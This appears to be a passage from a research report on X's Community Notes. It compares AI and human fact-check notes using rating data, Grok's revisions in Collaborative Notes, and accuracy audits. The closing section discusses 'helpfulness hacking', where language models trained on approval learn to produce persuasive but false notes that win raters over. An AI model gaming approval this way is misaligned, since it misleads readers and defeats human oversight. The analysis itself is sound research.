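The tags that raters chose help to explain their preferences. Li and Bakker compared tags on AI and human notes on the same posts:

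| Tag | Kind of rating | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good sources | Helpful or somewhat helpful | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | Helpful or somewhat helpful | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Addresses the claim | Helpful or somewhat helpful | 69.0% | 68.3% |
| Note not needed | Not or somewhat helpful | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | Not or somewhat helpful | 21.8% | 26.5% |
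| Opinion or speculation | Not or somewhat helpful | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| Argumentative or biased | Not or somewhat helpful | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Incorrect | Not or somewhat helpful | 24.0% | 22.6% |

Raters mainly preferred the AI notes' sources and neutral wording. The differences for "Addresses the claim" and "Incorrect" were small enough to be due to chance, so this sample provides no evidence that raters thought AI notes were more accurate.

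AI notes cited Reuters almost five times as often as human notes did, while human notes cited X itself more than four times as often as AI notes did. Among links to sources graded by Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news sources, those in AI notes scored higher for factual reporting, at 3.48 out of 5 compared with 3.21 for those in human notes. But the site grades few social media links, and these can be the best evidence. For example, the original upload of an old video may prove that a post misuses it. Human notes that cited X received better ratings than other human notes.

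Obvious differences in style explain little of the AI advantage. AI notes were longer (36 words on average, versus 27), cited more links and were harder to read. Adjusting for these differences and for tone reduced the advantage at the political centre only from 0.104 to 0.088.

Raters' main complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need one. Li and Bakker found that raters often made this complaint when the AI writer had taken a joke, satire or personal opinion literally. In R Street Institute's larger dataset, "note not needed" was also the most common criticism of AI notes, appearing on 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings, versus 42.4% for human notes. One rejected AI note correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke. Another pointed out that a public figure was in Germany for a security conference, but the post was about what people had discussed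 there.

Some raters may instead have used the tag because they agreed with the post or thought an earlier note had already corrected it. The second reason was more likely to apply to AI notes, because they usually arrived later than human ones.

Li and Bakker's writer corrected some posts that needed no correction, but making it more cautious would lead it to skip more posts that do need one. It already skipped some of these. A human note became Helpful on 7.8% of the posts it skipped as not needing a note, and on 12.2% of those it skipped for lack of evidence.

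### Why the rates differ so much between studies

Across the whole platform, AI notes succeed more often than human ones, which appears to contradict the raw result of the field test:

| Period | AI: Helpful | Human: Helpful | Notes counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% | All notes: 31,464 AI and 392,451 human | R Street Institute |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 88.8% | 68.5% | Only notes with a verdict: 6,391 AI and 51,248 human | R Street Institute |
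| November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% | Notes on one AI writer's posts: 1,614 AI and 1,332 human | Li and Bakker |
| February to 5 May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% | All notes except Collaborative Notes | De and colleagues |

The choice of posts probably explains most of the contradiction. Human notes in the field test were about twice as likely to become Helpful as human notes across the platform. The test's posts were in English, users had already flagged them, and an AI writer had found evidence against them. On posts like these, 18.0% of human notes became Helpful, the same rate that R Street Institute found for AI notes in general.

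This also explains how Li and Bakker's AI writer could have a lower success rate than humans writing about the same posts and still beat 84.7% of individual human writers on X. Many of those writers were writing about posts on which any note would have had a low chance of success.

In R Street Institute's data, AI notes also received a larger share of "helpful" ratings, 66.0% compared with 62.8% for human notes. That difference seems too small to explain by itself why AI notes reach Helpful status twice as often. AI writers may be better at finding posts on which the two sides can agree, but that wouldn't be evidence that raters prefer their notes.

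In the institute's figures on politics, 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human notes became Helpful. The institute argues from this that AI writers produce notes that win agreement on divisive subjects far more often than people do. AI writers may instead be choosing political posts with simple errors, such as a wrong date or an old photograph. The study can't separate these explanations because it compares notes by subject, not notes on the same post.

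The institute's figures for satire need similar care because it sorted notes by the words they contained. Among notes it classed as being about satire or jokes, 25.9% of AI notes and 6.6% of human notes became Helpful. A note telling readers that a post is satire would fall into this group, but a note that took a joke literally might not, so AI writers could often miss jokes and still have the higher rate.

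The human totals also include notes defending a post as accurate, which X doesn't display. These made up 17.6% of human notes. If none of them became Helpful, the success rate of the remaining human notes was about 10.9%, not 8.9%.

Success rates among notes with a verdict, such as the 88.8% for AI notes, leave out undecided notes, even those with many ratings. R Street Institute used these rates to predict that 6,193 of 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings (88%) would become Helpful if more people rated them. In the field test, only 29.4% of AI notes with at least 50 ratings were Helpful, and nearly all the rest were still undecided. The institute excluded notes that the algorithm was holding back for one-sided support, but its prediction still looks much too high.

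AI notes' lead over human notes appears to have narrowed since the winter. AI notes were about twice as likely as human notes to become Helpful in R Street Institute's data, and about 1.6 times as likely in the later data from De and colleagues. The Community Writer's shares of proposed and Helpful notes in June 2026 imply that its notes were also about 1.6 times as likely to become Helpful as all other notes, including those by other AI writers.

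In the June paper, the Community Writer has a higher Helpful rate than human writers when Miller and colleagues leave out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings from both groups. The paper also gives a Helpful rate of 10.4% for human notes and says the Community Writer succeeded on between 7.9% and 10.5% of the posts it wrote about in the four main feeds. Those figures aren't comparable, because only the human one leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings.

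### One AI writer is not all AI writers

According to Miller and colleagues, Indicator found in May 2026 that AI writers had a higher Helpful rate than human writers, both across all their notes and for the median writer. The most prolific accounts heavily influence the overall rate, but the median reflects a typical writer, so a few very successful bots can't fully explain the difference.

Results still vary widely between AI accounts. In R Street Institute's data, seven accounts wrote about three-quarters of all AI notes, and at least 86% of the verdicts on each account's notes were Helpful. For two AI accounts that wrote far fewer notes, the shares were 31.6% and 46.2%, below the human average of 68.5%.

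Some people also do far better than the leading bots. In the list Mantzarlis published in November 2025, 15% of Zesty Walnut Grackle's notes were Helpful. Five of the nine humans on the list had higher rates, including one with 53 Helpful notes out of 69. The list ranks contributors by their number of Helpful notes, so it favours successful humans, but it shows that beating the average person is a low standard.

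The field test covers only one AI writer, which Li and Bakker built and refined over a month. That writer used general-purpose models not trained on Community Notes ratings, although it filtered its drafts with ClaimOpinion. The Community Writer relies much more heavily on ratings, so raters may prefer its notes by a wider margin, but nobody has published the same kind of comparison for it.

### Do raters react to the AI label?

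Raters can see which notes come from AI writers, so none of these studies measures their opinion of the text alone. Some people may rate a note lower because a machine wrote it, which would make the studies understate how much raters like AI writing. Others may rate it higher because they trust a machine to be neutral. De and colleagues found that 4.8% of the written suggestions on Collaborative Notes expressed resistance to the use of AI.

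Labeling notes as AI-written doesn't seem to make raters avoid them. When AI and human notes appeared within an hour of each other, the median AI note received 54 ratings and the median human note 57. These counts don't show whether the label changed the ratings people gave.

The order in which people read the notes could also affect their ratings. Someone who reads a good human note first may find the AI note repetitive, or judge it more kindly because the first note has already persuaded them. Li and Bakker couldn't tell which note a person had read first, and restricting the analysis to people who rated every note doesn't solve this.

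Some of the human notes in the field test may also have defended the post, and neither of the two data filters Li and Bakker describe would have removed them. If raters who wanted a correction gave those notes low ratings, part of the AI notes' advantage would reflect disagreement about whether the post was misleading, not a preference for how AI writes.

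## Do written suggestions improve AI notes more than ratings alone?

Nobody has tested this directly. The best evidence comes from Collaborative Notes, the system in which Grok drafts a note and rewrites it in response to contributors' ratings and comments. Later versions tend to score higher than first drafts, but few reach the public, and the comments may not have caused the gains.

Written suggestions could plausibly help. Suppose a note gives the wrong year for a video. A rater can mark the note not helpful and add the tag "Incorrect", but the AI writer won't know which detail is wrong. A suggestion can give the right year and link to the original upload. Keith Coleman told Engadget that suggestions could make models smarter through "continuous learning from community feedback", and that X might bring them to the AI Note Writer API if they worked well. In June 2026, the API gave AI writers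 only counts of ratings and tags, according to Miller and colleagues.

### How a Collaborative Note changes

When a top writer requests a note, Grok looks at the post, the replies, any images or video and any existing notes, then checks sources and writes a draft. Automated checks discard drafts that contain spam, aren't in English, or fail the tests of style and estimated accuracy described earlier.

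Contributors then rate the draft and may write suggestions. At launch, only people with a Writing Impact of at least 2 could suggest changes, according to Roboin's *X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes* (2026). This score depends on how often a contributor's own notes become Helpful. X has since relaxed the requirements for both requests and suggestions.

Before publishing a new version, the system considers whether the story has changed, whether to adopt any suggestions, and whether the new text differs enough from the old. Roboin reports that people who made suggestions get a notification when the note changes and can see whether the system adopted their suggestion and why. Revision can continue until the note's status locks, and each new version starts with no ratings.

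### What people suggested

De and colleagues collected every Collaborative Note up to 5 May 2026, about three months after the launch. They found 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts, fewer than two per post, and 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Only 10,601 of these were suggestions, so about 95% of the feedback was ratings, even though the system was designed around written feedback.

Two of the researchers read 100 suggestions to develop categories, and OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 then sorted all the suggestions into them. The table leaves out 143 suggestions that were too short or garbled to classify.

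| What the suggestion did | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged a claim in the note | 40.1% | The full clip shows that the speaker meant something else |
| Commented on policy or on whether the post needed a note | 21.4% | "Note not needed" |
| Added or requested context | 15.7% | Explain the difference between net worth and cash |
| Criticised a source | 7.3% | Wikipedia isn't reliable enough |
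| Gave a personal or moral opinion | 6.7% | Why is the note defending this person? |
| Objected to AI notes | 4.8% | Notes are for the community, not a bot |
| Asked for changes to wording or layout | 4.1% | Put the sources on a new line |

Almost half of the suggestions (48.8%) contained nothing anyone could check. About 13% included a link, and most of the other checkable ones gave a name, date or similar detail without one. The researchers didn't investigate how many of the checkable suggestions were correct.

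The people who rate Collaborative Notes, and whose advice the system uses, are more experienced than other raters but also more polarised. On average they had made 936 ratings, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes over the same period, and had been rating for slightly longer (984 days compared with 908). 83.3% had earned the right to write notes themselves. Their rater factors were more divided into two opposing groups.

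### Which suggestions Grok adopted

De and colleagues measured adoption for 7,004 suggestions. The suggestions they didn't measure probably concerned versions that Grok never replaced. Grok adopted criticisms of sources most often (37.7%), followed by changes to wording or layout (31.3%). It adopted only 4% of objections to AI and 1.2% of personal or moral opinions.

This pattern is mostly reassuring, because a complaint that a source is unreliable gives Grok a specific problem to fix, unlike an insult. Suggestions with checkable details also did better than those without. Suggestions that gave little or no usable guidance were more than twice as likely to be rejected as those that proposed a specific edit.

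To decide whether Grok had adopted a suggestion, the researchers gave another copy of Grok the suggestion and the old and new versions of the note. Their prompt, taken from X's published code, told the model to answer "no" if in doubt. This method can identify a change that matches a suggestion, but it can't show that the suggestion caused the change. Grok might have found the same error without help, or responded to someone else who had pointed it out. The researchers compared GPT-5.5's categories with human judgments and found good agreement on the purpose of suggestions and the evidence in them, but they don't report a similar check on Grok's adoption labels.

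### Did the revisions work?

De and colleagues found that the final version of a note had a significantly higher helpfulness score, on average, than the first. Few scores rose steadily, and many went up and down between versions. Notes with seven or more versions improved more than notes with two or three. The researchers conclude that human feedback makes notes more helpful.

Part of the improvement could be luck, because Grok is much more likely to revise a note that has scored badly. Suppose all of Grok's versions of a note are equally good, but their scores vary because different people rate them. If the first version happens to score well and becomes Helpful, Grok will probably leave it alone, so there is no second score to compare. Grok tries again when the first score happens to be low, and the next one will probably be higher. Average scores would therefore rise after revision even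 if rewriting had no effect.

The change in raters also makes versions harder to compare. On posts with at least two versions, only 40.9% of the people who rated the first version rated the second. The share fell to 30.5% for the third version and 21.7% for the fifth. The algorithm adjusts for raters' leniency and viewpoint, but a later version might still score higher because the people who disliked the first one had stopped rating.

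To find out which suggestions helped most, the researchers used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Their analysis covers only 285 of roughly 8,500 revisions, or about 3%, because they needed cases where Grok had adopted at least one suggestion and both versions had enough ratings for a score. These revisions were probably on posts that attracted more attention than usual.

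Three types of suggestion were associated with larger gains in score: challenges to a claim (0.085), comments on policy or the need for a note (0.086), and changes to wording or layout (0.081). Each gain is about a fifth of the 0.40 that a note needs for Helpful status. The estimates for added context and for criticism of sources, the type Grok adopted most often, were also positive but could be due to chance.

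The result for policy comments is hard to explain, since a comment like "Note not needed" gives Grok no guidance on what to change. Such comments may be most common when Grok has misunderstood a post, which is also when a new attempt could help most.

Notes with lower starting scores improved more. A version that started 0.10 lower gained about 0.067 more from revision, other things being equal. De and colleagues reasonably point out that worse notes have more room to improve, but random variation in the scores would produce the same pattern. If the scores were entirely random, a version that started 0.10 lower would gain 0.10 more on average.

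Who made the suggestions mattered less. Revisions gained 0.037 more if they involved someone who had rated more Collaborative Notes than most, and 0.034 less if they involved someone with a strongly partisan rater factor. Long experience and the right to write notes made no clear difference, which suggests that newer contributors could also give useful advice.

None of these estimates compares suggestions with ratings alone. Grok adopted a suggestion in all 285 revisions, so the analysis can only compare some suggestions with others. X could test the difference by showing Grok the ratings but not the written suggestions for a random half of the notes.

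For now, the closest comparison is with the Community Writer's revisions, which it makes without written comments. According to Miller and colleagues' figures, 5.7% of the posts where it submitted a revision gained a Helpful note. That is higher than the success rate of Collaborative Notes, but the Community Writer submits so few of the revisions it drafts that selectivity alone could explain the difference.

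### Why so few reach the public

Over the same period, 1.8% of Collaborative Notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. The Collaborative Notes that got a verdict also took longer to get it, counting from the first version. Social Media Today had expected that drafting notes with AI and refining them quickly would get corrections to readers sooner.

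Counting every version separately explains only a little of the gap. If the 1.8% refers to all 19,146 versions, about 345 became Helpful. Even if each was on a different post, just over 3% of the 10,600 posts got a Helpful Collaborative Note, which is still about a third of the human rate and less than a quarter of the rate for other AI notes.

A shortage of ratings probably matters more. The median Collaborative Note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to become Helpful, so at least half of the Collaborative Notes had almost no chance of getting that status.

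Revision makes the shortage of ratings worse because ratings don't carry over to the new version. Suppose a note is as good as Note B in the earlier example, which would score 0.63 with unlimited ratings. By the same rough formula, it would score 0.47 with 15 ratings, enough for Helpful status. If Grok instead publishes three equally good versions and each gets five of those ratings, each scores only 0.32 and none appears on X. A revision therefore has to improve the note enough to make up for the lost ratings.

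De and colleagues propose carrying some of a note's earlier ratings forward to its new version. The system could compare the ratings of people who rated both versions to estimate what everyone else would think of the new one. They also suggest notifying earlier raters when a note changes. Both ideas address the problem, but people who return to rate a second version may not be typical of those who don't.

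Scarce ratings don't seem to be the whole explanation, however. Collaborative Notes averaged 25.7 raters each, though a few notes with many raters raised the average. Other AI notes averaged 33.1, only about 30% more, but were almost eight times as likely to become Helpful.

Collaborative Notes may also deal with harder posts. No one had proposed any other kind of note on 76.5% of the posts that received a Collaborative Note. Top writers may request notes on posts that are difficult to correct, or other writers may not have seen those posts or may have thought they needed no correction. Top writers may also have requested notes that they would otherwise have written themselves.

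A separate study, *Request a Note: How the Request Function Shapes X's Community Notes System*, offers some support for this explanation. It examined 98,685 posts on which users had requested notes and found that contributors neglected the political content that requesters emphasised. Political posts are often harder to correct in a way that satisfies both sides. But Collaborative Notes did worse than other notes on every topic that De and colleagues compared, so the mix of topics can't explain the whole gap. Within each topic, the posts that received Collaborative Notes could still have been harder to correct.

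How the systems choose posts probably matters too. An AI writer using the API can skip a post if a note seems unlikely to succeed, and its quota gives it good reason to. Collaborative Notes start from a person's request, and if a draft fails the automated checks, Grok can try again up to ten times. Collaborative Notes should therefore cover more posts that other writers would have skipped, but with a lower success rate.

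Dislike of AI is a weaker explanation, because other AI notes succeed more often than human ones. De and colleagues say that people may still resent being asked to help improve Grok's work, or feel that they have to write a suggestion as well as give a rating. The 4.8% of suggestions that objected to AI can't show how common these feelings are, because people who feel strongly may not take part.

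Collaborative Notes may be worth having despite their low success rate. On 65.9% of the posts where one became Helpful, no other note did. Most of these notes therefore gave readers a correction they wouldn't otherwise have seen, unless the request discouraged someone from writing their own note.

### Are suggestions a better guide to accuracy?

Suggestions can contain factual evidence, which ratings can't. One contributor pointed out that a video came from October 2024, not 2026, which anyone can check by looking for the original. A hundred "not helpful" ratings would be a strong reason to revise the note, but they wouldn't include the correct date.

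But De and colleagues measured improvement with the helpfulness score, so they can't tell whether the notes became more accurate. Suppose a contributor finds that a note on vaccines misquotes a study, and Grok corrects the quotation. If the correction annoys one side, the note's score will fall and the change will count as making the note worse. If Grok instead adopted a false suggestion that both sides liked, the score would rise.

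The regression found no clear extra gain in note ratings when the suggestions included links or other checkable details. Such evidence may still help, since a sample of 285 revisions may be too small to detect a modest benefit, and a suggestion without a link can still be right.

Another weakness is that Grok both writes and revises the notes. If it misreads a source when drafting a note, it may misread the source again when a contributor points out the mistake, and then reject a valid correction. Raters can mark the revised note not helpful too, but Grok will also write the next version. A different model, or a person who had checked the source, would be less likely to repeat the error.

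De and colleagues suggest relying less on an LLM's judgment and more on which suggestions have worked in the past. That could make the notes more popular, but if "worked" means "raised the score", the system would also accept corrections based on whether they win approval. Their estimates imply that it would then be more likely to act on a request for different wording than on a complaint about a bad source.

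## Are the notes that raters approve factually accurate?

Most notes that raters approve are probably accurate, but the best direct evidence comes from human-written notes about COVID-19 vaccines. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent audit of the AI-written notes that reached Helpful status.

The system can err by showing a false note or by withholding a true one. An audit of displayed notes can find only the false ones, so finding true notes that were withheld requires separate evidence. A stricter threshold would show fewer false notes but withhold more true ones, and the algorithm's designers chose a strict threshold.

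### The vaccine study

In 2024, the medical journal *JAMA* published a study of Community Notes led by researchers at the University of California, San Diego. They took a random sample of 205 notes on COVID-19 vaccines from the year that began in December 2022. Reviewers, including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged each note's accuracy. According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, 97% of the notes were accurate, 2% were partially accurate and one note (0.5%) was inaccurate. The reviewers agreed about accuracy on 96% of the notes before they discussed their differences.

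This result is unlikely to be due to luck. The researchers found 657 vaccine notes in all (The Washington Times, 2024) and sampled 205, almost a third. A sample of that size puts the true share of accurate notes between about 94% and 99%.

The study probably describes published notes, not all proposed notes. The researchers counted 45,783 notes on all subjects in that year. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, counted 1.5 million notes over the programme's first four years, of which 135,000 were rated Helpful. That one-year total fits the number of Helpful notes much better than the number of proposed notes.

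If 97% of all the proposed vaccine notes were accurate, X could have picked notes at random and the study would have found the same result. To tell how much the raters contributed, we would also need to know how accurate the notes they turned down were.

The subject may also have made the notes easier to get right. Allen and Ayers, in *X's Community Notes Are a Model for Public Health Success*, partly attribute the accuracy of the notes they studied to a narrow focus on clear factual errors, such as the claim that vaccines contain 5G chips. About half of the notes concerned side effects and 37% concerned conspiracy theories. Only 5% dealt with how well the vaccines worked, where the evidence kept changing.

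The study's reviewers also gave 7% of the notes a low rating for their sources, which included blogs and tabloids, but found only 2.5% less than fully accurate. At least 4% of the notes must therefore have been fully accurate despite a poor source. A note can also be inaccurate because it misreports a good source.

Research on other subjects is less direct. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* cites a 2022 comparison by Saeed and others, who found that Birdwatch notes agreed with professional fact-checks significantly more often than they disagreed. It also cites Zhao and Naaman, who found that a crowd-checking project in Taiwan largely agreed with traditional fact-checkers. This agreement is encouraging, but it isn't independent confirmation when a note takes its conclusion from a fact-check.

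### What nobody has checked about AI notes

The main studies of AI notes measure raters' approval rather than accuracy. R Street Institute treats the share of verdicts that are Helpful as a sign of quality. Li and Bakker compare ratings and statuses, and De and colleagues compare helpfulness scores and the time to a verdict. Miller and colleagues cite the *JAMA* study as evidence that Community Notes are accurate, but its sample dates from before X admitted AI writers. They evaluate AI notes by their ratings, statuses and views.

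Indicator compared several thousand posts that people and AI writers had fact-checked, and collected the sources and languages of nearly 61,000 Helpful notes. A list of sources can't show whether the notes reported them correctly.

Offline tests can have a similar problem. *GitSearch* (2026), which presents a method for generating notes, has an evaluator score each AI note from 1 to 5 for "fact alignment", or how consistent its facts are with those in a human-written Helpful note on the same post. This assumes that the human note is accurate, which an audit would have to check. If the human note is wrong, an AI note that repeats the mistake will score well and an accurate one will score badly.

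The closest thing to an audit is a November 2025 analysis by the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). Its researchers examined notes from eight AI accounts and found numerous ones that were inaccurate or missed important context. One note overlooked Trump's second term, and another called him a "private citizen". Raters kept both from being shown.

This is evidence that raters can catch an AI writer's mistakes, but only obvious ones. Raters can tell that a note names the wrong president without opening a link, but a wrong figure from page 40 of a report would be much harder to spot. The analysis also gives no error rate, and well over three-quarters of the notes written since September, by people and AI alike, had no verdict.

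A false note can do harm without raters' approval, as the note on the "No Kings" video did. CJR reports that Senator Ted Cruz based a post on screenshots of the note and later deleted the post. The AI writer eventually proposed a correction that included a screenshot of its own mistake.

The rejection rate doesn't measure errors either. R Street Institute looked at examples of AI notes with Not Helpful status and found that they were often accurate but missed the point. One gave the precise source of a viral clip that was obviously meant as entertainment. Raters in the field test chose the tag "Incorrect" about equally often for AI and human notes, so the tag doesn't establish which are more accurate.

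At the current scale, even a low error rate would regularly produce false notes. The Community Writer had Helpful notes on 3,637 posts in June 2026. If those notes were as accurate as the vaccine notes, about 90 would be less than fully accurate and about 18 would be wrong. The real numbers could be higher or lower, because the Community Writer covers many more subjects and makes different kinds of mistakes than volunteers do.

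### True notes that never appear

True notes can fail to win raters' approval even when the evidence is public and easy to find. On the night of 3 June 2026, the Associated Press's automated feed for the Los Angeles mayoral primary added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates. A minute later it updated another group, which included the conservative challenger Spencer Pratt. Somebody took a screenshot between the two updates, and viral posts claimed that Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes. He had actually gained 21,870 votes across both updates, more than either of his main rivals.

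In *Why X's Community Notes is struggling*, DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim and together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes correctly rejected the claim, citing sources such as the county's results page. None of the 60 had reached Helpful status when she downloaded the data on 10 June, though one, on a sarcastic post, was approved later.

Most of these notes had plenty of ratings, but raters on the two sides did not agree. The US attorney in Los Angeles, who served under Trump, had reviewed the county's records and called the claim false, so the evidence against it did not come only from Pratt's opponents.

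Eight of the notes defended the rumour. Raters kept these false notes off X, but they also kept off the true ones. In this case, X would have done better by showing a note picked at random, since 85% of the proposed notes were accurate.

DiResta chose this case because the system had failed, so it can't show how often such failures occur. The AI writer she built later has met the same resistance from raters. When a real but rare case of a noncitizen voting turned into a rumour about a rigged election, she thought her bot could add context by linking to research on voter fraud from both the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Brennan Center. But raters frequently reject notes that go beyond a narrow correction. They also vote down well-established facts that are awkward for their side, sometimes dismissing the note as opinion.

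Broader counts suggest that missing corrections are common:

- Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* gives the share of posts fact-checked by the news agency AFP's US bureau since April 2025 that carried a corrective note. It was 20.5% on X and 3.0% on Instagram.
- On the day of the 2024 US presidential election, 29% of the fact-checkable posts that Mantzarlis and Mahadevan analysed had a Helpful note, according to DW's *Fact check*.

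These figures include posts on which nobody proposed a good note, so they overstate how many true notes raters held back. Morgan Wack has tried to measure that more directly. Bruns (2026), in *Patterns in Fact-Checking for Community Notes on Xitter*, summarises a conference talk in which Wack said the need for agreement between the two parties suppresses more than 40% of genuinely helpful notes. Bruns doesn't explain how Wack decided which notes were genuinely helpful, and the figure depends heavily on that decision.

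Wack also found that easily checked claims were more likely to get a note. Only 4.6% of claims that were plausible but hard to check got one. These may be the most harmful claims, because people are more likely to believe them. Writers have little reason to take them on, since a note that takes a day of research earns no more credit than one that takes five minutes. An AI writer's quota also counts Helpful notes without regard to their difficulty.

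Political division adds to the problem. In a 2026 *Science Advances* study, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the design of Community Notes leads it to correct too little polarising content. Agreement between the two sides is hardest to get on the subjects that divide them most. This affects AI notes too. In R Street Institute's data, 13.2% of AI notes on war and conflict reached Helpful status, compared with 18.0% of AI notes overall.

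### When agreement is evidence of truth

An approval is evidence that a note is accurate only if raters are more likely to approve accurate notes than false ones. How strong the evidence is depends on the ratio between those two chances. The figures in this table are invented, but they show how the ratio can vary:

| Rater | Chance of approving an accurate note | Chance of approving a false note | Ratio |
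|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the source | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Belongs to the side that the note pleases | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| Belongs to the side that the note annoys | 45% | 15% | 3 |
| Can't tell whether the note is true | 70% | 70% | 1 |

Suppose that half the proposed notes on a subject are accurate, so the odds that a given note is accurate are 1 to 1. Each independent approval multiplies those odds by the rater's ratio, which is how many times more likely the rater is to approve an accurate note than an inaccurate one. Ten approvals from the side that the note pleases raise the odds to about 6 to 1, while five from each side raise them to about 600 to 1. This is the argument for a bridging algorithm. People who would rather a note were false have a reason to look for its mistakes, so their approval is stronger evidence that it is accurate.

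The calculation depends on three conditions. At least some raters must check the evidence or already know the facts. Their mistakes must be independent, because five people who all trust the same faulty article add no more evidence than one person would. Finally, the two sides must be biased in opposite directions, so that each catches errors the other would miss.

Lay people can judge accuracy well under good conditions. In a 2021 study, *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Jennifer Allen and colleagues asked members of the public to judge news stories from the headline and opening sentence alone. The average judgments of small, politically balanced groups agreed with those of professional fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. The participants hadn't researched the stories, so a crowd's general knowledge can sometimes make up for not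 reading the sources.

Community Notes raters work under different conditions, however. The researchers chose which stories people judged, whereas raters on X largely choose which notes to rate. Those who feel strongly about a post may be the most likely to rate its notes. Raters also have to judge whether a note is worth showing, not just whether it is true.

### How the conditions fail

A rating doesn't show whether the rater opened the note's link. For its cost estimates, R Street Institute assumes that a rating takes a minute and a half, including the time to read the post, assess the note and its sources, and choose tags. If that assumption is about right, a rater has time to compare two photographs but not to read a scientific paper.

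Raters who don't open the link can still react to the publisher's name. Borenstein and colleagues found that notes linking to professional fact-checkers were more likely than other notes to receive the tag for good sources, but also more likely to receive the tag for missing or unreliable ones. Some raters may have read the articles and disagreed about them, but it seems at least as likely that many were giving their opinion of fact-checkers.

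A note can also mislead by misrepresenting the post. DW, the German broadcaster, describes a note that shifted a post's subject from systemic inequality to black boys as perpetrators of crime. Readers who followed the link in the post could see the distortion, but others had no warning of it.

Raters on both sides can share a mistake even when they do check. In the Los Angeles case, a Collaborative Note on a post with 2.9 million views said that the results showed a batch in which Pratt had received no additional votes. It cited NBC News and Wikipedia. Grok had confirmed that the screenshot was real, because news sites had displayed those numbers for a minute, but it hadn't checked whether the claim about the votes was true. A rater who looked for the same numbers could have made the same error. Raters didn't agree on the note, and later versions were accurate. If the subject hadn't been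 political, nobody would have had a particular reason to object to the note.

Grok could also make raters' mistakes less independent. Many users ask it whether posts are true, and one note in the Los Angeles case cited Grok's answer that the post was correct as its evidence. Raters gave that note Not Helpful status. But if raters on both sides ask Grok about a note that another version of Grok wrote, they may approve an error because Grok repeats it. Nobody seems to have measured how often raters do this.

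Lay readers can check some claims themselves, but others are beyond even a careful reader. Borenstein and colleagues reproduce a post that uses a map of California to argue that Joe Biden won the state by fraud. Its note points out that the map shows Ronald Reagan's re-election in 1984, which anyone can confirm on Wikipedia. Another post they reproduce says that Thailand will cancel its vaccine contract with Pfizer. Its note cites the Associated Press, which had obtained a denial from an official at Thailand's National Vaccine Institute. A lay rater can't realistically repeat that reporting and has to decide whether to trust the Associated Press.

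### Notes that depend on professional fact-checkers

For claims like the one about Thailand, someone else has already checked the facts before the note is written. Borenstein and colleagues measured how often notes rely on professional fact-checkers in a set of 664,000 English notes from January 2021 to January 2025. They left out notes that defended a post and notes about advertising, spam or phishing. At least 5% of the remaining notes linked to a professional fact-check. The share was 7% among Helpful notes and 1% among Not Helpful ones.

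Overall, 5% of notes cited fact-checks, about four times the 1.2% that an earlier study found, possibly because the earlier study used a shorter list of fact-checking organisations. Notes were especially likely to cite fact-checks when they dealt with health, science, scams, or claims that belong to a wider narrative or conspiracy theory, which are the subjects raters are least able to assess without help.

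The researchers conclude that people can't produce high-quality notes independently of professional fact-checking. This is somewhat stronger than their figures support, since about 93% of the Helpful notes contained no link to professional fact-checking. But counting links misses indirect dependence. A note may cite a newspaper article that itself relies on a fact-check, or its author may have read a fact-check and then linked to the original document.

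AI writers may depend on fact-checkers even more. Mahadevan's bot searches PolitiFact and Google's database of fact-checks before the rest of the web. DiResta's election bot often can't read official information directly, because many state and local government websites block automated visitors and officials often post their explanations on social networks the bot can't read. It then has to wait for a reporter or fact-checker to publish the same information elsewhere.

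This limits how much AI writers can add to the supply of accurate notes. They can spread a fact-check to hundreds of posts within minutes, but they can't investigate a new claim by, for example, calling an election office. Meta's decision to end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States could therefore affect notes on X if it leaves fact-checkers with less money to investigate new claims.

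### What Helpful status tells a reader

Helpful status is most informative about a note's accuracy when ordinary people can check the claim and one side would prefer the note to be false. For example, raters can easily compare a doctored photograph of a politician with the original, and the politician's opponents would have liked the fake to be real. If those opponents still approve a note saying the photograph is doctored, the note is very likely to be right.

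DiResta says that the system also works very well on scams, miracle cures, AI-generated images and videos taken out of context, where neither side has a stake in the claim. Because the two sides have no opposing biases to correct each other on these topics, the evidence that a note is accurate must come from raters' own knowledge and checking. That may be enough for a video that anyone can trace. But if a note quotes a technical figure that few people understand, approval from both sides may mean only that the note sounds reasonable and cites a respectable source.

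A reader can infer much less from the absence of a note. Suppose that on a heated subject, raters approve 5% of the accurate notes that go against their side and 1% of the false ones. One such approval is strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds that the note is accurate by five. A refusal is very weak evidence that the note is false, because these raters refuse 95% of accurate notes and 99% of false ones. Even ten independent refusals would reduce the odds of accuracy by only about a third. A reader in Los Angeles who took the lack of a note as a sign that the rumour had withstood scrutiny would have been misled on all 29 posts.

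## Could a persuasive but false AI note win approval from both sides?

A persuasive but false AI note could win approval from both sides, though nobody knows how often this happens. Experiments outside Community Notes show that language models trained on human approval can learn to win it without becoming more accurate. However, a short note with a link gives a model much less room to persuade than most of those experiments did.

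### What designers and critics feared

Li and colleagues named this danger "helpfulness hacking" in their 2025 proposal for AI writers. They thought the bridging algorithm, which X had calibrated on notes by humans, might need adjusting so that polish didn't count for too much. One option was to take account of whether a person or an AI wrote the note. According to Miller and colleagues, the algorithm still scored both kinds the same way in June 2026.

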